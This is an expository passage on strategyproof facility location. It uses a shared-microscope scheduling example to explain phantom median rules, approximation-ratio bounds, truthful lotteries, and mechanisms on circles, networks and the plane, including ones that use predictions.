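1. Suppose a truthful rule starts the run at y, and Cleo's report is later than y. Replace her report with the end of the day, and call the new start z.
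2. If z were later than y, some agent with Cleo's original ideal point would prefer z and would gain by making this change. If z were earlier than y, an agent who really wanted the end of the day would gain by submitting Cleo's original report. So z equals y.
3. In the same way, every report later than y can move to the end of the day, and every report earlier than y can move to the beginning, without changing the outcome.
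4. If nobody reported y itself, all the reports are now at the two ends. Under an anonymous rule, the outcome then depends only on how many are at the late end. This number can be anything from 0 to n, which gives n + 1 possible outcomes, and these are the phantoms. If somebody did report y, a similar argument places y between two phantoms.

Pareto optimality requires one phantom at each end of the day. These two cancel out in the median, which leaves n − 1 phantoms. Without Pareto optimality, the manager can place all n + 1 phantoms anywhere. If there are three users and the manager puts all four phantoms at 13:00, the run always starts then, even if everyone wants 8:00.

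Without anonymity, a rule needs a separate parameter for every subset of the agents. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) states the general formula as

f(x) = min over S of max{ maxⱼ∈S xⱼ, β(S) },

where S ranges over all sets of agents and β(S) never increases when S gains members. Ada is a dictator, for example, if β(S) is 0 for every set that contains her and 1 for every other set. With twenty agents, the formula has more than a million parameters, compared with nineteen phantoms for an anonymous and Pareto optimal rule.

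The theorem depends on which preferences the agents may have. In step 2, the agent who prefers z may mind an early start much more than a late one. If every agent always prefers the time closer to their ideal, no such agent exists, and more rules are truthful. Suppose the run can start only at 8:00 or 18:00, and the manager counts each report as a vote for the nearer of the two. Nobody with these preferences gains by lying, but no set of phantoms produces this rule. When one user's report passes 13:00, the outcome can jump by ten hours, whereas under a phantom rule the outcome never moves further than the report does. Weymark notes that Jordi Massó and Inés Moreno de Barreda have characterised the additional rules, which are versions of Moulin's with certain jumps.

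The median is no longer truthful if preferences need not be single-peaked. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) points this out for phantom rules in general. Suppose Cleo likes 18:00 best but would rather start at 8:00 than at 10:00, because she teaches from 9:00. If she reports 8:00 instead of 18:00, the median moves from 10:00 to 8:00, which she prefers.

### No deterministic rule beats a factor of 2

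A manager who wants to minimise the max cost should start the run at 13:00, halfway between Ada's and Cleo's ideal times. That is five hours from each, so the max cost is 0.5. Any other start is more than five hours from one of those times.

The midpoint rule is not truthful because Cleo can gain by exaggerating, as she did when her ideal was 17:00. When her ideal is 18:00, she can gain only by reporting a time outside the day. If she reports 2, which is 4:00 the next morning, the midpoint moves to 18:00.

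A truthful rule can achieve a ratio of 2. If L is the distance between the earliest and latest ideal points, the lowest possible max cost is L/2. At any start between those two points, no user's cost exceeds L. Every rule with n − 1 phantoms chooses such a start, so its ratio is at most 2. For the three users, the median has a max cost of 0.8, which is 1.6 times the optimum, and the earliest report has a max cost of 1, which is twice the optimum.

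*Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013) gives a short version of Procaccia and Tennenholtz's proof that no deterministic truthful rule does better, and the argument also works for other objectives. Suppose a rule with a ratio below 2 exists, and apply it to two agents:

1. Ada's ideal is 0 and Cleo's is 1. The optimum is 0.5, and any start at or outside the two ideal points costs at least 1. To keep its ratio below 2, the rule must choose some y strictly between 0 and 1.
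2. Now let Cleo's ideal be y instead, while Ada's stays at 0. By the same reasoning, the rule must choose a point strictly between 0 and y, so Cleo has to wait.
3. If Cleo reports 1, the situation looks the same as in step 1, and the rule chooses y, her true ideal. She gains by lying, so the rule isn't truthful.

Adding agents whose ideal point is 0 does not affect the argument, so it holds for two or more agents. The argument uses only distance costs and does not rely on Moulin's theorem, so it also rules out the additional truthful rules that jump.

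### A lottery over three points

Procaccia and Tennenholtz reduced the ratio to 3/2 with a lottery. The manager starts the run at the earliest report with probability 1/4, at the latest with probability 1/4, and at the midpoint between them with probability 1/2.

For Ada, Ben and Cleo, the max cost is 1 if the lottery picks 8:00 or 18:00 and 0.5 if it picks 13:00. The expected max cost is therefore 1/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 1 + 1/2 · 0.5 = 0.75, which is 1.5 times the optimum. The ratio is the same whenever the reports are not all identical, because the expected max cost is L/4 + L/4 + L/4 = 3L/4 and the optimum is L/2.

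The lottery is truthful in expectation because an agent cannot reduce her expected distance from the facility by lying. Suppose her lie moves one end of the range outwards by a distance d. The lottery picks that end with probability 1/4, and it is now d further from her, so this adds d/4 to her expected distance. The midpoint comes at most d/2 closer to her, and the lottery picks it with probability 1/2, so this subtracts at most d/4, which is no more than the lie added. An agent can move an end inwards only if the end is her own ideal point, and then the end and the midpoint both move away from her.

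If Cleo reports 2, for example, the possible starts become 0, 1 and 2. Her expected cost is 1/4 · 1 + 1/2 · 0 + 1/4 · 1 = 0.5, the same as when she was honest. But if she knew the draw would select the midpoint, she would lie, so the lottery is not universally truthful.

A group cannot lower the expected costs of all its members either. The most promising plan would be to shrink the range from both sides, but the agents at both ends would have to take part. Their distances from any point add up to at least L, and their expected costs under honest reports add up to L, so they cannot both gain.

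| Rule | Start of the run | Social cost | Max cost | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest report | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | yes |
| Median | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | yes |
| Mean | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | no |
| Midpoint | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | no |
| Three-point lottery | 0, 0.5 or 1 | 1.4 on average | 0.75 on average | in expectation |

No lottery that is truthful in expectation has a ratio below 3/2. Procaccia and Tennenholtz again start with Ada at 0 and Cleo at 1. Wherever the run starts, their two costs add up to at least 1, so one of them, say Cleo, has an expected cost of at least 1/2. Now suppose Cleo's ideal is 2 instead. The expected distance between the start and the point 1 must still be at least 1/2, because otherwise Cleo would gain by reporting 2 when her ideal is 1. With two agents, the max cost equals half the distance between them plus the distance from the start to their midpoint, which is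 now 1. The expected max cost is therefore at least 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, while the optimum is 1.

### What a worst-case ratio means

A ratio of 2 is a guarantee for every input, so the manager needs no statistics about what users usually want. The lower bound is weaker, because it means only that every deterministic truthful rule does badly on some input, and that input may differ between rules. For example, the rule with both phantoms at 13:00 is optimal for Ada, Ben and Cleo.

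The ratio also does not describe typical performance. With three users, the median's max cost is twice the optimum only when the middle user agrees with one of the others. If Ben wanted 13:00, the median would be optimal, while the lottery's expected max cost would still be 1.5 times the optimum. If Ben's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere between Ada's and Cleo's, the median's max cost also averages 1.5 times the optimum, so the lottery improves the worst case but not the average.

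How a lottery compares with the midpoint depends on what the manager averages. The 0.75 figure is the average of the longest wait, and half the time Ada or Cleo waits the full ten hours. Before the draw, however, Ada and Cleo each have an expected wait of five hours, and Ben's is four. A manager who wanted to minimise the longest expected wait would find the lottery as good as the midpoint.

A ratio also treats small and large delays alike. Golomb and Tzamos (2017), in *Truthful Facility Location with Additive Errors*, give the example of colleagues scheduling a meeting. Five minutes more than the optimum is acceptable even if the optimum is zero, but doubling a wait of three hours can be very bad. They therefore measure the difference between a rule's max cost and the optimum, assuming that all ideal points lie in [0,1]. For the microscope, the results are:

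- *The median* can exceed the optimum by 1/2, or five hours. This happens when two users want 8:00 and one wants 18:00.
- *Putting all the phantoms at 13:00* limits the excess to 1/4, or two and a half hours. No deterministic truthful rule has a lower limit.
- *The three-point lottery* also has a limit of 1/4 on average, but a better lottery achieves 1/6, or 100 minutes, and this is the lowest possible. The manager can achieve it by running the three-point lottery with probability 2/3 and otherwise starting at 13:00 whatever the users report.

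The last rule has no finite approximation ratio. If all the users want 8:00, the optimum is zero, but a third of the time the run starts five hours late. The two measures can therefore lead to opposite choices, and the manager has to decide whether it is worse to make users wait when they all agree or to make some wait much longer when they disagree.

A manager may also have a forecast, for example from last month's bookings. *Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design* (2022) presents a deterministic truthful mechanism that uses a prediction of the best location. The mechanism is optimal if the prediction is correct and has a ratio of 2 however wrong the prediction is. Putting all n − 1 phantoms at the predicted midpoint achieves this, because the mechanism then chooses the midpoint if the prediction is correct and otherwise still chooses a start between the earliest and latest reports.

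Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Shahkarami (2024), in *Randomized Strategic Facility Location with Predictions*, asked whether a lottery could improve on this. They proved that, for any δ between 0 and 1/2, a mechanism that guarantees a ratio of 1 + δ when the prediction is correct cannot guarantee less than 2 − δ when it is wrong, even if the prediction includes every agent's ideal point. A manager can achieve any of these trade-offs by choosing at random between the prediction rule and the three-point lottery, so her choice of δ depends on how much she trusts the prediction.

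### Squared distances

One wait of eight hours adds as much to the social cost as eight waits of one hour, while the max cost depends only on the longest wait. The sum of squared distances is a compromise that includes every wait but gives long ones more weight. *Strategyproof Location on a Network and the mini-Sum-of-Squares Objective* (Feldman and Wilf, 2011) shows that the best possible ratios for this objective are 2 for deterministic rules and 3/2 for lotteries, as for the max cost, although the optimal point and the best lottery are different.

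The optimal point is now the mean. If m is the mean of the n ideal points, then for any start y,

Σ(y − xᵢ)² = Σ(m − xᵢ)² + n(y − m)².

The first term on the right is the lowest possible cost, and the second is the penalty for placing the facility away from the mean. For Ada, Ben and Cleo, the cost is 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.56 at the mean and 0.04 + 0 + 0.64 = 0.68 at the median. The median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean, so the penalty is at most as large as the first term, and the median's ratio is at most 2. No deterministic truthful rule guarantees a lower ratio. The proof for two agents is the same as for max cost, because placing the facility at either agent's ideal point again costs exactly twice the optimum.

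If the manager draws a user at random and starts the run at that user's report, the expected cost is always twice the optimum, because the penalty averaged over the users' ideal points equals the lowest possible cost, Σ(xⱼ − m)². For the three users, the expected cost is 1.12. Feldman and Wilf's lottery takes the mean with probability 1/2 and a random user's report otherwise, so its expected cost is always 1.5 times the optimum, here 0.84.

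Their lottery is truthful in expectation for much the same reason as the three-point lottery. If Ben reports a point d away from his ideal, the mean moves by d/n, which saves him at most d/(2n) on average. But with probability 1/(2n) the run starts at his own report, and this adds d/(2n) to his average distance. Feldman and Wilf showed that both lotteries belong to a larger family, in which each lottery takes several truthful rules, chooses one of their outcomes at random half the time, and otherwise uses the weighted average of the outcomes.

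*Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* connects the three objectives by raising each distance to a power p ≥ 1, adding the results and taking the p-th root. No deterministic truthful rule has a ratio below 2^(1 − 1/p) for this objective. The bound is 1 at p = 1, where the objective is the social cost, and approaches 2 as p grows and the objective approaches the max cost. At p = 2 the bound is √2, or 2 for the sum of squares without the root.

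The rule with the best worst-case ratio may not be the best on average. Jennings and colleagues assume that ideal points are spread uniformly over the day and find that the truthful deterministic rule with the lowest expected sum of squares spaces the n − 1 phantoms evenly, at 1/3 and 2/3 for three users. The rule chooses the phantom at 1/3 when two reports lie before it and one after it. On average, the first two are then at 1/6 and the third at 2/3, so the mean of all three is 1/3, the phantom's position.

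For Ada, Ben and Cleo, this rule starts the run at 11:20 and has a cost of about 0.573, slightly above the optimum of 0.56. But if two users want 8:00 and one wants 11:00, all three reports are before the first phantom, so the run starts at 11:00. The cost is then 0.18, three times the optimum of 0.06. The median would start the run at 8:00 and cost 0.09.

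## One facility on circles, networks and planes

The median rule needs the possible times to be ordered from earliest to latest. The times of a daily event have no such order, because they form a circle. Suppose the microscope now runs day and night, and the manager must choose a daily time for a calibration that all the users want to attend. An agent's cost is the distance between the chosen time and the agent's preferred time, measured the shorter way round the clock, so 23:00 and 1:00 are two hours apart.

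If the manager cuts the circle at midnight and takes the median as before, a person can gain by misreporting. Suppose Ada wants 2:00, Ben 10:00 and Cleo 23:00. The median is 10:00, which is 11 hours from Cleo's ideal. If Cleo reports 0:00 instead, the median becomes 2:00, which is three hours from her ideal. Her preferences are not single-peaked on the cut line, because she prefers 2:00 to 10:00 even though 10:00 lies between 2:00 and 23:00.

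### Dictatorship on the circle

James Schummer and Rakesh Vohra proved in 2002 that any deterministic truthful rule on a circle is a dictatorship if it can choose every point. The requirement that every point can be chosen excludes rules such as a majority vote between two fixed points, which is truthful but can never choose a third.

On the line, a phantom rule with two users and one phantom offers Ada all the times between Ben's report and the phantom, and chooses the one closest to her report. On a circle with the phantom at, say, midnight, two arcs connect Ben's report to the phantom, so the rule must also specify which arc it offers.

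- *The rule offers the shorter arc.* Ben wants 11:00 and Ada wants 18:00. The arc runs from midnight to 11:00, and its closest point to 18:00 is midnight, 11 hours from Ben's ideal. If Ben reports 13:00, the rule switches to the arc from 13:00 to midnight and chooses 18:00, only seven hours from his ideal.
- *The rule always offers the arc clockwise from midnight to Ben's report.* Ben wants 23:00 and Ada wants noon. The arc contains noon, so the rule chooses it, 11 hours from Ben's ideal. If Ben reports 1:00, the arc shrinks to one hour and the rule chooses 1:00, two hours from his ideal.

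Both lies work because Ben can reach a better outcome by going round the back of the circle, which is impossible on a line. The rule is safe from such lies if it lets Ada choose any point on the circle whatever Ben reports, which makes her the dictator, or if it always picks the point Ben reports, which makes him the dictator. Schummer and Vohra prove that no compromise between the two is safe.

They also studied networks, in which agents and the facility can be anywhere on a set of roads and distances follow the shortest route. If the roads form a tree, with no cycles, a version of the median is truthful and minimises the social cost. If the network has cycles, some agent is a dictator whenever her ideal point is on a cycle or on a road connecting two cycles. If her ideal point is on a dead-end branch, the other agents may be able to pull the facility towards the junction, but never beyond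 it.

A dictatorship's social cost can be far above the optimum. If 19 of 20 users want midnight and the dictator wants noon, it is 19 times as high. Allowing only a few possible times can help. Rogowski and Dziubiński (2025) note in *Improved Approximation Ratio for Strategyproof Facility Location on a Cycle* that anonymous truthful rules exist for circles with few permitted points, but that with many permitted points every truthful rule is close to a dictatorship.

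### A dictator drawn by lot

The manager can lessen the theorem's effect by drawing the dictator at random. This *random dictatorship* is universally truthful. Alon, Feldman, Procaccia and Tennenholtz showed in *Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks* (2009) that its ratio for social cost is at most 2 − 2/n on any network. The same bound holds wherever distances satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

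Let o be the best point, dᵢ the distance from o to user i's ideal, and D the sum of these distances, which is the lowest possible social cost. Suppose the manager draws user j. Any other user i then has a cost of at most dᵢ + dⱼ, the length of the route from her ideal to j's through o. The social cost is therefore at most

(D − dⱼ) + (n − 1)dⱼ = D + (n − 2)dⱼ.

The average of dⱼ over all users is D/n, so the expected social cost is at most D + (n − 2)D/n = (2 − 2/n)D.

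The group of 20 users shows that the bound is tight. With probability 19/20 the manager draws someone who wants midnight, and the social cost is 12 hours, the optimum. With probability 1/20 she draws the user who wants noon, and the social cost is 19 times the optimum. The expected cost is therefore 2 − 2/20 = 1.9 times the optimum.

### Better lotteries for the circle

Reshef Meir's *Strategyproof Facility Location for Three Agents on a Circle* (2019) introduced Proportional Circle Distance (PCD), a lottery that also chooses among the reports but with unequal chances. With three users, the chance of choosing a user's report is proportional to the length of the arc between the other two reports that does not pass through hers.

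Suppose Ada wants midnight, Ben 8:00 and Cleo 14:00. The arcs opposite them are 6, 10 and 8 hours long, so their chances of being drawn are 6/24, 10/24 and 8/24. Ben has the highest chance, and his ideal has the lowest social cost. If the three users wanted 8:00, 9:00 and 10:00 instead, the middle user's chance would be 22/24, so PCD would come close to the median rule.

Ada's expected distance is (10 · 8 + 8 · 10)/24, or 6 hours 40 minutes. If she reports 1:00, an hour closer to Ben's time, the arc opposite Cleo shrinks to seven hours and the arc opposite Ben grows to eleven. This shifts probability from Cleo's ideal to Ben's, which is closer to hers. But her own report, which still has a chance of 6/24, is now an hour from her ideal, so her expected distance rises to 164/24 hours, or 6 hours 50 minutes.

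PCD extends to any odd number of users. With 2k + 1 users, the arc opposite a user runs between the users k places ahead of her and k places behind. If all but one user want midnight, the arc opposite the remaining user has length zero, so PCD never picks that user. PCD is therefore optimal on the input where random dictatorship does worst. But on other inputs, PCD's ratio approaches 2 as the number of users grows.

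Rogowski and Dziubiński tossed a coin to choose between random dictatorship and PCD, so the expected cost is the average of the two mechanisms' expected costs. They proved that it is at most 7/4 of the optimum for any odd number of users. This bound improves on random dictatorship's ratio of 2 − 2/n only for nine or more users, since that ratio is about 1.71 for seven. *Strategyproof Facility Location for Five Agents on a Circle using PCD* (Farjoun, 2025) shows that, for five users, PCD alone has a ratio of 7 − 4√2, or about 1.34, compared with 1.6 for random dictatorship. In September 2026, Hau Chan, Jianan Lin and Chenhao Wang achieved a ratio of 3/2 for any number of users from three up.

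### Searching for mechanisms by computer

It is hard to determine by hand how much better a lottery could be, because a mechanism must specify a lottery for each of infinitely many combinations of reports. *Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs* (Rogowski and Dziubiński, November 2026) develops a way to bound the best possible ratio from above and below.

For the lower bound, suppose that reports and outcomes must be whole hours. A mechanism for three users is then a table of 24⁴ (about 332,000) probabilities, one for each combination of three reports and an outcome. Expected distances are weighted sums of these probabilities, so the truthfulness conditions are linear inequalities, as is the condition that the expected social cost be at most α times the optimum. A linear program can therefore find the smallest possible α.

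This α is also a lower bound for the whole circle. If a truthful mechanism chooses 9:20, the manager can replace that outcome with 9:00 with probability 2/3 and 10:00 with probability 1/3. The expected distance stays the same for every user whose ideal is a whole hour, so any truthful mechanism for the circle yields a truthful one for the hours whose ratio is no higher. The proof of the bound is a list of weights, one for each inequality. Multiplying the inequalities by their weights and adding them up shows that α cannot be smaller. A simple program can check the sum exactly, however the weights were found.

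For the upper bound, Rogowski and Dziubiński divide the space of reports into small cells and let the outcome probabilities vary linearly within each. The expected costs are then quadratic on each of finitely many pieces, so a program can verify truthfulness and the ratio for the entire continuous circle. They used large language models to search for the mechanisms and the weights, and separate exact programs to check the results.

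| Network | Users | No truthful mechanism is below | A verified mechanism achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 3 | 1.0591 | 1.1075 |
| Circle | 4 | 1.0891 | 1.2503 |
| Two junctions joined by three equal roads | 3 | 1.0782 | 1.2028 |
| Two junctions joined by six equal roads | 6 | 1.1402 | – |

The verified mechanism for three users on a circle has 23,400 cells, so a manager could hardly explain it. PCD has a ratio of 5/4 in this case and can be stated in one sentence. The main value of the search is to show that no mechanism, however complicated, can bring the ratio for three users below 1.0591. Meir had proposed a variant of PCD with a ratio of 7/6 for three users, but Rogowski and Dziubiński showed that it is neither truthful nor within 7/6 of the optimum.

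### The coordinate-wise median

In a plane, people can gain by misreporting their locations if the facility is placed to minimise total distance. Suppose the manager places the microscope on a campus this way. With coordinates in hundreds of metres, Ada's office is at (−1, 0), Cleo's at (1, 0), Ben's at (−1, −1) and Dan's at (1, 1). The total distance is lowest at (0, 0), where the line from Ada to Cleo crosses the line from Ben to Dan. But if Cleo reports (1, 2/3), the crossing moves to (1/2, 1/2), and she walks 71 metres instead of 100.

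The *coordinate-wise median* avoids this by taking the median of the east–west positions and the median of the north–south positions separately. It is truthful because a user who lies can only move each median away from her own coordinate. Its ratio for social cost is √2, or about 1.41. *Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Barak, 2026) gives an example with k users at (1, 0), k at (0, 1) and one at (0, 0). Both medians are 0, so the facility goes to (0, 0) and the social cost is 2k. At (1, 0) it would be about 1.41k.

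The ratio never exceeds √2. The coordinate-wise median minimises total walking distance along a grid of streets parallel to the axes, and a grid route is at least as long as the straight line and at most √2 times as long. The total straight-line distance under the rule is therefore at most its total grid distance, which is at most the total grid distance to the best point, which is at most √2 times the optimum. Goel and Hann-Caruthers proved in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) that no deterministic truthful rule for the plane does better.

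The worst example depends on how the grid is aligned. If the manager turned the axes by 45 degrees, the same rule would be nearly optimal for Barak's 2k + 1 users, but other users would be badly aligned. Barak therefore turns the axes by a random angle. A line segment of length 1 at angle θ to the axes has a grid length of |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which averages 4/π over all angles. The argument about streets then gives an expected ratio of 4/π, about 1.27. The lottery is universally truthful because the angle does not depend on the reports.

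A lottery that chooses only reported points cannot do better than 4/π. If many users are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the centre is at distance 1 from each user, but every reported point is on average 4/π from the others. Whether another kind of truthful lottery could go below 4/π is an open question. Song (2026), in *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median*, extended the exact calculation to objectives that give longer distances more weight.

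### The longest walk

For max cost in the plane, no deterministic truthful rule does better than a dictatorship, which has a ratio of 2. Lotteries reach 3/2 on the line. *Improved Lower Bounds and Output Augmentation for Facility Location Mechanisms* (Gomes, Klumper and colleagues, July 2026) presents a truthful lottery for the plane with a ratio of √2, which is lower than 3/2. Balkanski and colleagues had conjectured that with two agents the facility should stay on the line between them, in which case 3/2 would remain the limit.

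Suppose Ada is at (0, 0) and Cleo at (1, 0). They are opposite corners of a square, and the lottery places the facility at one of the other two corners, (1/2, 1/2) or (1/2, −1/2), with equal probability. Both users are then √(1/2), or about 0.71, from the facility. At the optimal location, the midpoint, both would be 0.5 away.

Nguyễn, Perotin and Simon (2026), in *Strategic Facility Location in Euclidean Spaces*, found the same lottery and gave a short proof that it is truthful. Whatever Cleo reports, a quarter turn around Ada moves one possible site onto the other. The same turn moves Cleo's true position to a point √2 away. Because rotation preserves distance, Cleo is as far from the first site as the turned point is from the second. Her distances to the two sites therefore add up to the length of a path from her position through the second site to the turned point. That path is at least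 √2 long, so her average distance is at least √2/2, which is exactly what she gets by reporting honestly.

The same idea removes the need for chance when the users are on a line but the facility can be placed off it. A radio mast serving a straight road, for example, can stand beside it. If the road users' reported positions span a length L, the manager puts the mast opposite their midpoint, at a distance of L/2 from the road. A user at one end who exaggerates by δ moves the mast δ/2 towards herself along the road, but also δ/2 further from the road, so the square of her distance from the mast rises from L²/2 to L²/2 + δ²/2. The mast's distance from the road works like the charge that made the midpoint rule truthful when users could pay.

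With many users, however, the plane is harder than the line. Gomes and colleagues prove this in three steps:

1. Put equal groups of users at the corners of an equilateral triangle whose corners are at distance 1 from its centre. Wherever the facility goes, its distances to the three corners add up to at least 3. Its expected distance from some corner is therefore at least 1.
2. Spread the users at that corner around a circle centred on it, with radius √3, the side of the triangle. If they changed their reports one at a time, none of these lies could bring the facility closer to the corner on average. Its expected distance from the corner is therefore still at least 1.
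3. If these new positions are the true ones, the optimum is √3, with the facility at the corner. But if the facility is at a distance r from the corner, some user on the opposite side of the circle is almost r + √3 away. The expected max cost is therefore at least about 1 + √3.

As the number of users grows, this gives a lower bound of 1 + 1/√3, or about 1.577. Nguyễn and colleagues raised it to 1.6054 by September. Their best mechanism for the plane has a ratio of at most 2 − (3 − √2)/(n + 2), which is 1.87 for ten users and approaches 2 for large groups, so a wide gap remains. The gap closes in spaces with more dimensions. In *Maximum-Cost Strategic Facility Location*, Hastings and Ivkov (2026) repeatedly split a group of users in new directions to prove that no constant below 2 is achievable for all numbers of users and dimensions, so a truthful lottery is hardly better than a dictator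 for a large group in many dimensions.

Some of the earlier comparisons reverse on networks. The three-point lottery needs an earliest and a latest report, which a circle does not generally have. Alon, Feldman and colleagues found another lottery that achieves 3/2 for max cost on a circle. They also showed that on trees, where the median minimizes social cost, no truthful lottery can guarantee a max-cost ratio much below 2.

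### Using a prediction that may be wrong

If a mechanism uses a prediction of the best location, its *consistency* is its approximation ratio when the prediction is correct, and its *robustness* is its worst-case ratio, however wrong the prediction is.

Agrawal and colleagues' 2022 rule for max cost on the line, which puts all the phantoms at the predicted time, has a consistency of 1 and a robustness of 2. If Ada, Ben and Cleo again want a daily run at 8:00, 10:00 and 18:00, the ratio depends on the prediction as follows:

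| Predicted time | Start of the run | Longest wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | 13:00 | 5 hours | 1 |
| 15:00 | 15:00 | 7 hours | 1.4 |
| 20:00 | 18:00 | 10 hours | 2 |

If the reports span a length L and the prediction is off by e, the ratio is 1 + 2e/L, up to a maximum of 2.

This prediction costs the manager nothing, because no deterministic truthful rule has a ratio below 2 even without one. For social cost in the plane, she has to pay for her trust. Agrawal and colleagues add cn imaginary users at the predicted location, rounded down to a whole number, and take the coordinate-wise median of everyone. The parameter c, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the prediction. The consistency is √(2c² + 2)/(1 + c) and the robustness √(2c² + 2)/(1 − c), and no deterministic, anonymous and truthful mechanism has a better combination. Barak improved it for small c by turning the axes at random:

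| Weight c | Consistency, fixed axes | Robustness, fixed axes | Consistency, random axes | Robustness, random axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 1.29 | 1.58 | 1.27 | 1.56 |
| 0.25 | 1.17 | 1.94 | 1.17 | 1.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 3.16 | 1.05 | 3.16 |

Random axes without a prediction already give a ratio of 1.27. A weight of 0.1 on the prediction doesn't improve that guarantee when the prediction is right, and worsens it when the prediction is wrong. A manager who uses the prediction at all should therefore give it a weight above 0.1.

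A forecast may also predict each user's position instead of the best location. If a share δ of these forecasts is wrong, Barak's version has a ratio of at most the smaller of 1 + 4δ/(1 − 2δ) and 4/π. The forecasts improve the guarantee only if fewer than about 6% are wrong.

All these mechanisms are truthful only if the users cannot influence the prediction. If this month's reports are used to make next month's forecast, Cleo may accept a worse start time now to shift that forecast to a later time.

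## Choosing one closing time or one moment of closure

A manager who closes the microscope for everybody may be choosing when to shut it down for the night or when to stop it briefly for recalibration. Each choice is a single point on a line. The set of truthful rules differs between the two because users want the shutdown close to the time they name and the recalibration far from it.

### When to shut down for the night

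Suppose the microscope can now run until midnight, and everybody has to stay until it closes. Ada would like it to close at 17:00, Ben at 18:00 and Cleo at 22:00, and each dislikes it closing earlier or later than that. This is facility location on a line, so the median rule is truthful. It closes the microscope at 18:00, with a social cost of 1 + 0 + 4 = 5 hours. The mean rule would close it at 19:00, but Cleo could move that to 19:40 by reporting 24:00.

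### Users who do not mind a later closing time

Now suppose users can go home when they finish. Ada finishes at 17:00 and loses time only if the machine closes earlier, so her preferences have a plateau from 17:00 to midnight instead of a single peak.

Closing at the median of the finishing times is still truthful. If the machine closes at or after 17:00, Ada has everything she wants. If it closes earlier, she can change the median only by reporting a time before the current closing time, which moves the closing time even earlier and makes her worse off.

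But the median is no longer a good choice. If Ben and Cleo have the same kind of preferences, closing at 18:00 takes four hours from Cleo and benefits nobody. Choosing the latest report, 22:00, harms none of the users and is also truthful.

If the manager doesn't know which users have a plateau, she can ask each user for a range of acceptable times. Lederer (2025), in *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain*, studies the *endpoint-median rule*, which counts each range as two votes, one at each end, and takes the median of all the votes. If all three users accept any time after they finish, the votes are 17:00, 18:00, 22:00, 24:00, 24:00 and 24:00. The two middle votes are 22:00 and 24:00, so the machine closes at 22:00 if the manager takes the earlier one. If each user has a single ideal time, each votes for it twice, and the machine closes at 18:00 as before.

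This rule also minimises the total distance to the users' ranges. The distance from a closing time y to a range [l, r] is

(|y − l| + |y − r| − (r − l)) / 2.

The last term does not depend on y, so the manager only has to minimise the total distance to the ends of the ranges. The median of those ends does this. Lederer proves that the rule is truthful if users like all the times in their range equally and never prefer a time further outside it to a closer one. The result does not cover a user who prefers 22:00 but offers a wider range to be helpful. She might get a better closing time by offering only 22:00.

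### Lying as a favour

A truthful rule does not stop a user with nothing at stake from lying to help a colleague. Suppose again that everybody has to stay until closing, but Ben is away and does not care when that is. The other two ideal times are 17:00 and 22:00, and the manager takes the earlier one as the median. If Ben claims to want 22:00, the median moves to 22:00, and Cleo gains five hours at no loss to Ben.

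De, Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference*, asked which rules prevent such favours when each agent either has single-peaked preferences or does not care at all. They required that no two agents can misreport together so that one gains and the other does not lose. With three or more agents, if every closing time must be possible, the only rules that qualify apply Moulin's rule, with all the phantoms at a single target time, to the agents who care, and use a separate default if nobody does.

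If the target is 18:00, which lies between Ada's and Cleo's ideal times, the machine closes at 18:00 whatever Ben reports. A manager who wants to prevent favours therefore has to give up the median, which minimizes social cost.

### A moment to avoid

For the second question, the machine again runs from 8:00 to 18:00, but it must stop once for a recalibration short enough to treat as an instant. Each user has a busiest moment and wants the stop as far from it as possible, so preferences are single-dipped.

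The median is now a poor rule. If Ada is busiest at 9:00, Ben at 14:00 and Cleo at 15:00, the machine stops at 14:00, the worst moment for Ben. The median is also not truthful, because Ben can move the stop to 9:00 by reporting 8:00 as his busiest time.

Feigenbaum and Sethuraman (2014), in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for One-Dimensional Hybrid and Obnoxious Facility Location Models*, show that under a truthful deterministic rule, Ada can bring about at most two moments of closure by changing her report while everyone else's stays fixed. Of the moments she can bring about, a truthful rule must give her the one furthest from her busy moment. That is always the earliest or the latest, so the rule never chooses one in between. When there are two, she gets the later one if she is busy before their midpoint and the earlier one if she is busy after it. With single-peaked preferences, by contrast,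 a phantom rule can let her bring about any moment in a whole interval.

### Why only the two ends remain

Suppose the rule also respects *unanimity*, which means that if all users have the same favourite moment, the rule chooses it. A user who is busy before 13:00 likes 18:00 best, and one who is busy after 13:00 likes 8:00 best. Could the rule compromise on 13:00 when Ada is busy at 8:00 and Ben at 18:00? The following steps show that it could not:

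1. Keep Ben's report at 18:00. If Ada also reports 18:00, unanimity requires a stop at 8:00. Her two possible moments are therefore 8:00 and 13:00. She gets 13:00 if she reports 10:00, and 8:00 if she reports 11:00.
2. Now let Ben report 8:00. If Ada reports either 10:00 or 11:00, both users appear to like 18:00 best, so the machine stops then.
3. Ben's two possible moments are therefore 13:00 and 18:00 if Ada reports 10:00, and 8:00 and 18:00 if she reports 11:00.
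4. Suppose Ben is really busy at 14:00. He must get the further of his two moments, which is 18:00 if Ada reports 10:00 and 8:00 if she reports 11:00.
5. If Ada is really busy at 11:00, an honest report stops the machine at 8:00, three hours from her busy moment. If she reports 10:00, it stops at 18:00, seven hours away. She gains by lying.

The same argument, with different times, rules out every other moment between the two ends. Feigenbaum and Sethuraman combined their result with one by Ibara and Nagamochi to prove that, for any number of agents, a truthful deterministic rule has at most two possible outcomes. These might be 10:00 and 16:00, but if the rule must respect unanimity, they have to be 8:00 and 18:00. Manjunath (2014), in *Efficient and strategy-proof social choice when preferences are single-dipped*, characterised all the truthful rules that respect unanimity.

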